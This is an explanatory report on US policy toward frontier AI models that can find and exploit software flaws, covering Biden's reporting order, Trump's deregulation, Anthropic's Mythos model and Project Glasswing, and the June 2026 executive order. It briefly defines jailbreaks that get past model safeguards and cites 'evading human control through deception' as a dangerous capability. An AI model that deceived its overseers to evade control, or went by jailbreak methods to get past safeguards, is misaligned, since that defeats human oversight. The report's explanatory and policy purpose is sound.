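# Fear of AI-enabled hacking and US government action on frontier AI models

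## Software flaws, AI models and US policy before April 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. By 2026 the best of them could search software for flaws and write code that used those flaws to break in. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at both. Over the following months the US government, citing national security, began reviewing frontier models before release, delayed some of them and, in one case, ordered a company to suspend access. The same administration had spent 2025 removing rules on AI, arguing that regulation slowed American companies in a race with foreign rivals. The size of this policy change depends on what federal policy on AI models contained before the announcement.

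### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make software do something its owner did not intend. For example, a program might set aside room for a 64-character name but never check the name's length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory and usually crashes the program. But an attacker who works out what that memory holds can choose the extra characters so that the program runs the attacker's own instructions. Code that reliably uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system is called an exploit.

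Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks. Researchers find flaws by reading code, or by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Most of these crashes can't be exploited. Modern operating systems also randomize the layout of memory and block many obvious attacks, so a working exploit often has to combine several vulnerabilities.

Even then the attacker has only a foothold, typically on one machine and with few permissions. The attacker next tries to gain administrator rights on that machine, collect stored passwords, and move from computer to computer until reaching one that holds data worth stealing or controls equipment worth shutting down. Many intruders skip the first stage and get in with a stolen password or a deceptive email. An AI model might help at any of these points, and what it adds to an attacker's abilities beyond existing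 tools is called its uplift.

Defenders do much of the same work as attackers. A security researcher who finds a flaw first can tell the software's maker, which then writes and releases a fix (a patch). Researchers often write an exploit too, since a working break-in is the best proof that a flaw matters. The skill is therefore hard to limit to one side. According to lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the small group of infrastructure companies with early access to Mythos have reportedly used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, early enough for repairs before the flaws became public.

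The most valuable flaw for an attacker is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and it also helps attackers find the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft had issued a patch, the WannaCry worm spread through Windows computers in some 150 countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote at the time that the exploit it used was among those stolen from the National Security Agency.

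An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can cut off. They also add safeguards, which are training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, so the developer cannot withdraw access later.

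### The agencies

Six federal bodies recur in the events of 2026.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the most sensitive US government networks. It answers to the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber-defence agency. It helps other federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to secure their networks.
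- The National Cyber Director works in the White House, advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the agencies.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models.
- The Treasury looks after the security of the financial sector. In June 2026, as CIO Dive reported, President Donald Trump also told it to build a "clearinghouse" with industry to coordinate the discovery, checking and patching of vulnerabilities.
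- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control bureau, decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country.

The NSA's two jobs can conflict over a zero-day, because a flaw its analysts could use against a foreign target may leave American networks open to the same attack.

### Biden's reporting order

Official concern about AI models that find vulnerabilities predates Mythos by two and a half years. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduces the category "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters and suits a wide range of uses.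 It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it does.

The definition lists three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evading human control through deception, and enabling powerful cyberattacks against many kinds of target through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added technical measures to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Biden's officials were thus regulating a model's underlying abilities, which users can reach if they find a jailbreak.

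Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct industry for the national defence. Companies developing or planning to develop such models had to keep the government informed about their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing where testers act as adversaries. Until official guidance on red-teaming was issued, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on several dangers, including "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits".

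A duty like this needs a test that a company can apply before it knows what its model can do. For the interim, until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the order used computing power. The duty covered any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report as well, if a cluster could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The two figures fit together. At full theoretical speed, a cluster on the second threshold would reach the first in

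10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or a little under twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical speed and would take longer.

Computing power is easy to measure but is only a proxy for hacking ability. A very large model might be poor at finding vulnerabilities, while a smaller, better-trained model that is not subject to the duty might be good at it.

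The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Agencies with authority over critical infrastructure had to assess each year how AI might expose it to failures and attacks, with CISA's director coordinating across sectors. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks.

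The reporting rules required developers to disclose information but gave officials no power to approve, delay or stop a release. A company that reported alarming test results had complied with the rules.

### The turn to a light touch

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced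 Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's later order, of June 2026, resemble those in the Biden order he had rescinded.

Vice President JD Vance stated the new attitude most plainly at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, as quoted by the law firm Steptoe; he was there to talk about "AI opportunity". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the government's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023, and renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". CAISI kept much of the institute's work. A hearing charter of the House Science Committee (2026) lists the tasks Lutnick gave it, including unclassified evaluations of national-security risks from AI, with cybersecurity named first.

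Export rules followed the same course as domestic ones. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI diffusion rule. It required licences for exporting advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for buyers who posed no security concern. It also introduced export controls on model weights, which Steptoe (2025) calls the first ever. The controls excluded open-weight models. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that they covered advanced closed-weight models, and that the threshold was again 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

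Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would repeal it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

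The rule remained legally in effect after the announcement. A year later, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), lawyers at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. They also held that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The bureau did not remove most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For eighteen months, including all of spring and summer 2026, the regulations therefore contained a control on exporting the weights of top American models that officials had been told to ignore.

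Enforcing it would probably have changed little for ordinary customers abroad. Lawyers at the firm Wiley explain the bureau's long-standing position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that hosts software on an American server and lets foreigners use it remotely has not exported anything, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Developers sell access to closed models this way. On that reading, a control on weights would apply to a company that shipped its model to a foreign data centre, but not to one that answered a foreign user's questions from a server in Virginia.

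### Testing inside the Action Plan

The White House published the plan that Trump had ordered, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Axios (2025) read it as giving industry a "green light" to move as fast as it liked, and the opening pages support that reading. After introducing innovation policy, the plan turns first to red tape (archived copy in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). White House officials wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They recommended identifying federal rules that hinder AI, and limiting federal AI funding for states whose laws might hinder its use. They also wrote that the decision to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer".

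In the later part of the plan, on diplomacy and security, the same officials warned that the strongest models might soon bring "novel national security risks", and they listed cyberattacks first. They argued that because American companies lead, China and other rivals will probably soon have models with the same dangers as American frontier models, so a government that tests domestic models learns about foreign ones early. This argument does not depend on distrust of American developers, which may help explain why the plan could call for testing while also attacking red tape.

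Several recommendations followed from it. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national-security risks, "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with help from agencies with expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It was also to examine rival countries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Federal agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers to keep such evaluations up to date.

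In a separate passage on critical infrastructure, officials wrote that as AI models get better at coding, "their utility as tools of both cyber offense and defense will expand". They called AI an excellent defensive tool that infrastructure operators could use to stay ahead of new threats. They proposed a centre for sharing intelligence on AI-related security threats, which would sit under the Department of Homeland Security and work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. They also wanted CISA's incident-response handbooks rewritten to take account of AI.

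Bullock (2025) put the section on frontier-model evaluations first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Steptoe observed that the plan's language on evaluations, interpretability and control would be familiar to people who work on AI safety. Testing was under way by January 2026, when the House Science Committee described CAISI as a body that tests the most advanced American and foreign models.

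Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the administration's earlier approach to export restrictions on American AI models as "hands off", which is fair for exports but would be wrong for testing. By July 2025, before the reviews of 2026, the administration had already accepted that frontier models might be dangerous in hackers' hands and that the government ought to examine them. It had not decided what to do if an examination went badly. The plan's recommendations on testing do not require companies to hand over models, define a level of ability that should cause alarm, or mention delaying a release. In one respect they were weaker than Biden's order, which made reporting compulsory.

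### The last months before Mythos

Trump's next large step on AI was Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he complained of "50 discordant" state regimes and called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress acted, the order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. The Attorney General had 30 days to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of the most onerous ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

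Trump also asked advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The order does not name laws about catastrophic risks from frontier models among the exceptions, although it leaves room for additions. It cites national security as a reason for American dominance in AI but does not mention hacking. One provision, however, pointed towards more federal oversight by directing the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws.

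Reluctance to impose new federal controls lasted into the spring. On 13 March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official called the discussions preliminary.

Commerce nevertheless had one compulsory power it could use quickly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can use an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security ties the power to activities that Commerce finds may involve weapons of mass destruction, and reports that the department had used it fairly regularly to keep semiconductors and chip-making equipment from particular buyers in China. The government does not publish these letters.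 They often precede a public rule but take effect without one.

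## From the Mythos announcement to the June 2026 executive order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Senior officials already knew about the danger. A week earlier, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC. The executives included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies. Vance had championed deregulation but became worried after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD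 Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

Over the next eight weeks, officials warned the banks, argued with Anthropic about who should have the model, considered making developers prove their models safe, and settled on a voluntary scheme.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named its access programme Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Officials later adopted the term "trusted partners" for organisations that can use a restricted model before, or instead of, the public.

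The partners run Mythos on their own code, and on open-source code that many others depend on, and fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, since open-source maintainers would have to deal with many of the reports. It also promised that within 90 days it would publish what it had learned. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but once the description is public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic had it in April.

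Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. It expected the restriction to offer only brief protection because other developers would soon have comparable models, perhaps including some developers less interested in safety. The company had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release later models of the same class once safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

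### The warning to the banks

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned; Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

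Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning the failure of one could endanger the wider financial system. In one of Anthropic's published examples, its security team used the model to compromise a web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. None of the examples involved a bank's own systems. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major lenders that Friday.

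The bank chiefs received a warning but, as far as anyone has reported, no new rules. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He also told the network that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its own announcement, Anthropic presented the restriction as its decision and mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with the government. Both accounts could be true, but Hassett was already speaking as if the release date depended on officials being satisfied, though no federal rule required that.

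### The supply-chain dispute

Meanwhile, Anthropic and the administration were fighting in court. A month before the Mythos announcement, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in an unrelated dispute over the military's use of AI.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude, its family of models, for the mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

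Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that he would have the company designated a risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said months of talks had stalled over these two exceptions alone. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

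Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Pentagon officials replied that both terms were vague, and that they could not rely on a supplier that might object to a lawful operation. Each side has a point, but the label fits the disagreement poorly. The US government normally reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had openly stated the limits the Pentagon objected to. OpenAI and Google signed contracts for "all lawful purposes", though both say their agreements respect the same two limits.

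Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the designation was legally unsound and in any case narrow. He read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department, so a defence contractor could keep using Claude for everything else.

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so the litigation ran in two courts. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider government ban. On 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. After both rulings, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon could not give Anthropic contracts, but other agencies could work with it and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon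 work.

The final rulings also differed. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. She found it hard to reconcile "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" with the Pentagon's continued efforts to seek work with Anthropic after the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said on 20 November that the court probably would,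 because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why agencies wanted the model anyway

Civilian departments had little stake in the Pentagon's argument. The Department of Energy looks after the security of the electricity grid, and the Treasury looks after the security of the financial system. Both could use Mythos to find where companies and local governments were open to attack. "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid. So you want Anthropic," an administration official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The official added that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models.

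A second official was more suspicious and accused Anthropic of "fear tactics", arguing that its warnings about what Mythos could do for hackers were winning it allies in a government that had excluded it. Anthropic clearly did benefit from the alarm. But despite doubting the company's motives, the official accepted that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model".

The NSA was using Mythos by mid-April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although it belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. The department was still arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security while the NSA used the most powerful of them.

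Other agencies got mixed signals. In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet departments that his office was setting up protections that would allow them to start using Mythos, as Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* reports. Barbaccia works in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Within days an OMB spokesperson said the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies" and planned no policy change, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

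On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, at the White House. Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together* reports that both sides called the talks productive. Later that month White House staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation, and they held "table reads" of possible wording with companies. A later Axios *Scoop* quotes one source as saying the aim was to "save face and bring em back in".

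Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explained to Axios how the government had got into this position (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*). When an agency regulates by contract, she said, its bargaining position becomes the whole administration's policy by default, and other agencies that dislike the result look for exceptions. In this case, that search took a long time. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that some agencies still had no White House guidance on Mythos in June, and that Anthropic had itself briefed federal information officers in early May.

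### Seventy more organisations

Anthropic soon proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. Administration officials told the company they disagreed with the plan. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an official confirmed this on 29 April.

One objection to widening access was security, because each additional organisation brings more accounts, employees and contractors through which a model can leak. According to Lowenkron and Anderson, a small group in a private online forum had already gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the restrictions.

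The other objection concerned computing capacity. Running a large model for many users takes many chips, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, and other officials thought that Anthropic had fewer than its competitors. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting that they feared new users would slow the government's own work with Mythos. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive. In effect, officials were asking for priority as a customer, which had little to do with protecting the public, and some of the organisations that would have had to wait were also defending against hacking.

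Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government. Officials confirmed only that they had told Anthropic they disagreed with the expansion, so some headlines overstated the case by reporting that the White House had blocked it. Still, a company hoping to end a government-wide ban might well have treated the officials' disagreement as an instruction.

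The disagreement lasted about a month at most. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly twice the number that officials had opposed. Many came from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with its partners and the US government for several weeks, but did not say that officials had withdrawn their objection. Partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part of the work. In October, Anthropic made Glasswing part of a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

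### Drug-style approval and voluntary testing

In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to vet frontier models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, found that some officials wanted to examine new models aggressively while others wanted to keep regulation light. One proposal would have made review before deployment a condition of government contracts. Mitchell's sources attributed the new interest in vetting to Mythos and to fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks before the November midterm elections. An industry source also saw a legislative benefit, saying that Democrats had become more willing to negotiate over the administration's proposed national AI law since the news of possible vetting.

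Hassett described the most demanding version on 6 May. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that future models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. A similar system for AI would make release unlawful by default and put the burden of proof on the developer. Biden's order, which Trump had rescinded as too burdensome, only required companies to report.

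Bessent also stressed safety, speaking of a "very important calculus" between safety and innovation. Wiles then wrote in a rare post on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and that America's innovators, "not bureaucracy", would drive safe deployment. Wiles did not mention Hassett or drugs, but Mitchell took the post as a sign that FDA-style approval was unlikely. No version of the order that later became public contained such a system.

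A voluntary alternative already existed at the Commerce Department. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI to test their models before release. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

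Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government can take part. CAISI's announcement describes the results as a basis for sharing information and voluntarily improving products, and does not mention any power to delay a release.

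### The signing that Trump called off

By the third week of May, the White House had an order ready and had invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. The draft would have set up a voluntary programme in which developers gave the government a model up to 90 days before release. Semafor reports that it included some oversight of powerful new models but no official licensing regime. By then the administration had dropped compulsory approval, and the remaining argument was over how much to ask of companies that could in principle refuse.

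Hours before the ceremony, Trump called it off. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Axios reports in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* that Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to him since the previous evening. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, wanted the order.

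The industry was split. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's source, and Axios found technology companies broadly in favour of testing. Some critics of the draft asked whether 90 days of government access would prevent a company from sharing its model with allied countries that wanted to test it themselves. Others asked why the Treasury should lead on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which CISA and NIST normally do.

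Opponents also had allies inside the White House, including, according to Semafor, officials at the National Economic Council and members of the vice president's staff. Hassett directs that council, and Vance had been among the first senior officials to be alarmed by Mythos, so both men had people in their own offices who disagreed with them on this question. These last conversations with the president seem to have influenced the decision to call off the signing more than any new evidence about the models did.

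### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a reduced version of the executive order in private on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He opens the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), by praising his own removal of constraints on developers, then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" that agencies must deal with together.

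Section 2 deals with the defence of computer networks and the repair of software. Its deadlines fell 30 or 60 days after the signing.

| Clause | Task | Lead | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Give priority to defending national security systems, such as intelligence and military command networks | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| 2(b) | Do the same for the Department of War's own systems | Secretary of War | 2 July |
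| 2(c) | Issue binding directives to civilian agencies, expand AI-enabled defensive services, and help others to obtain such tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for developers of advanced AI vulnerability detection | OMB | 2 July |
| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

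The clearinghouse is meant to deal with the duplicate and sometimes mistaken reports of flaws that maintainers receive when many organisations use capable models to scan the same widely used software. Glasswing had made this problem worse. The Treasury was to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws were real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. Participation is voluntary. Trump kept the Treasury in charge despite the doubts in May and gave the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director consulting roles.

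Clause 2(c) also requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most powerful restricted models "where appropriate". So the administration wanted these models to reach more defenders, a month after it had opposed giving Mythos to 70 more organisations.

Section 3 of the executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

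Trump's order is narrower than Biden's. It relies on measured hacking ability instead of a threshold of computing power, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the benchmark is secret, developers cannot look up the threshold. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests more openness than the order promises.

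The director of the NSA makes the final determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other representatives of the Department of War. This determination could concern the threshold, the status of a particular model, or both. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as a power to decide which systems qualify.

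The Commerce Department has a smaller role. It advises on the benchmark and the framework through NIST, but the NSA director is not required to consult it. The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The NSA, which conducts foreign espionage, therefore makes the final decision on which commercial models deserve special attention. This choice has a practical justification, since few other bodies know as much about real cyber operations, but the NSA also has its own uses for a model that finds zero-days.

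**Early access.** The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered. It could then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release "to other trusted partners". Officials had to protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

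Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and software companies on 1 September and to everyone on 1 December. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 2 August, 30 days before the banks and companies receive the model. Many reports misstate this period as 30 days before public release. Defense One, for instance, writes of "30 days of pre-public access". On that reading, the government's access would begin on 1 November, two months after the banks had received the model.

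The order does not set the time between a model's release to partners and its release to the public, so a developer could leave a single day or several months between them. The order is also unclear about a company that skips the partner stage, although the common reading would probably be roughly correct in that case.

The same confusion affects the comparison with the May draft. Axios and Defense One describe the draft's period as 90 days before release or before public access. If that is accurate, the change to 30 days was not a simple cut of two thirds, because the new period ends at an earlier event, the model's release to its first outside partners. If a model then spends three months with trusted partners, officials might see it just as far ahead of the public as under the draft. Developers still gained something, because they could give a model to those first partners after a month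 at most.

The framework also lets developers and the government choose trusted partners together. In April, officials had objected to Anthropic's choices from outside the selection process, with no agreed procedure for doing so. The order lets them take part from the start.

Clause 3(c) bars anyone from reading "this section" as authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 to carry out Hassett's drug-approval idea. But the clause only governs how the section is interpreted, and does not remove powers that officials hold under other laws. Defense One overstates the clause by reporting that the order forbids agencies to impose such requirements. The White House summary omits the words "in this section", which makes the promise sound broader than it is.

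Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and describes it as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The latter claim is hard to reconcile with CAISI's record. The order's new elements were the NSA's role, a defined period of early access, and a say for the government in who else could use a model before its public release.

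Section 4 of the order tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who commit further crimes while doing so. It names existing federal laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and mentions the use of AI agents to obtain data illegally. It creates no new crimes, which a president cannot do by executive order, and places no duty on the companies whose models attackers use.

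**Other powers.** Section 5 consists of clauses found in most executive orders. One prevents the order from creating rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days. Another preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", so Commerce's export controls did not change, including its power to send a single company an is-informed letter.

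## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. The requirement applied only to Anthropic, which switched both models off worldwide that evening. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and promised the government more access to future models.

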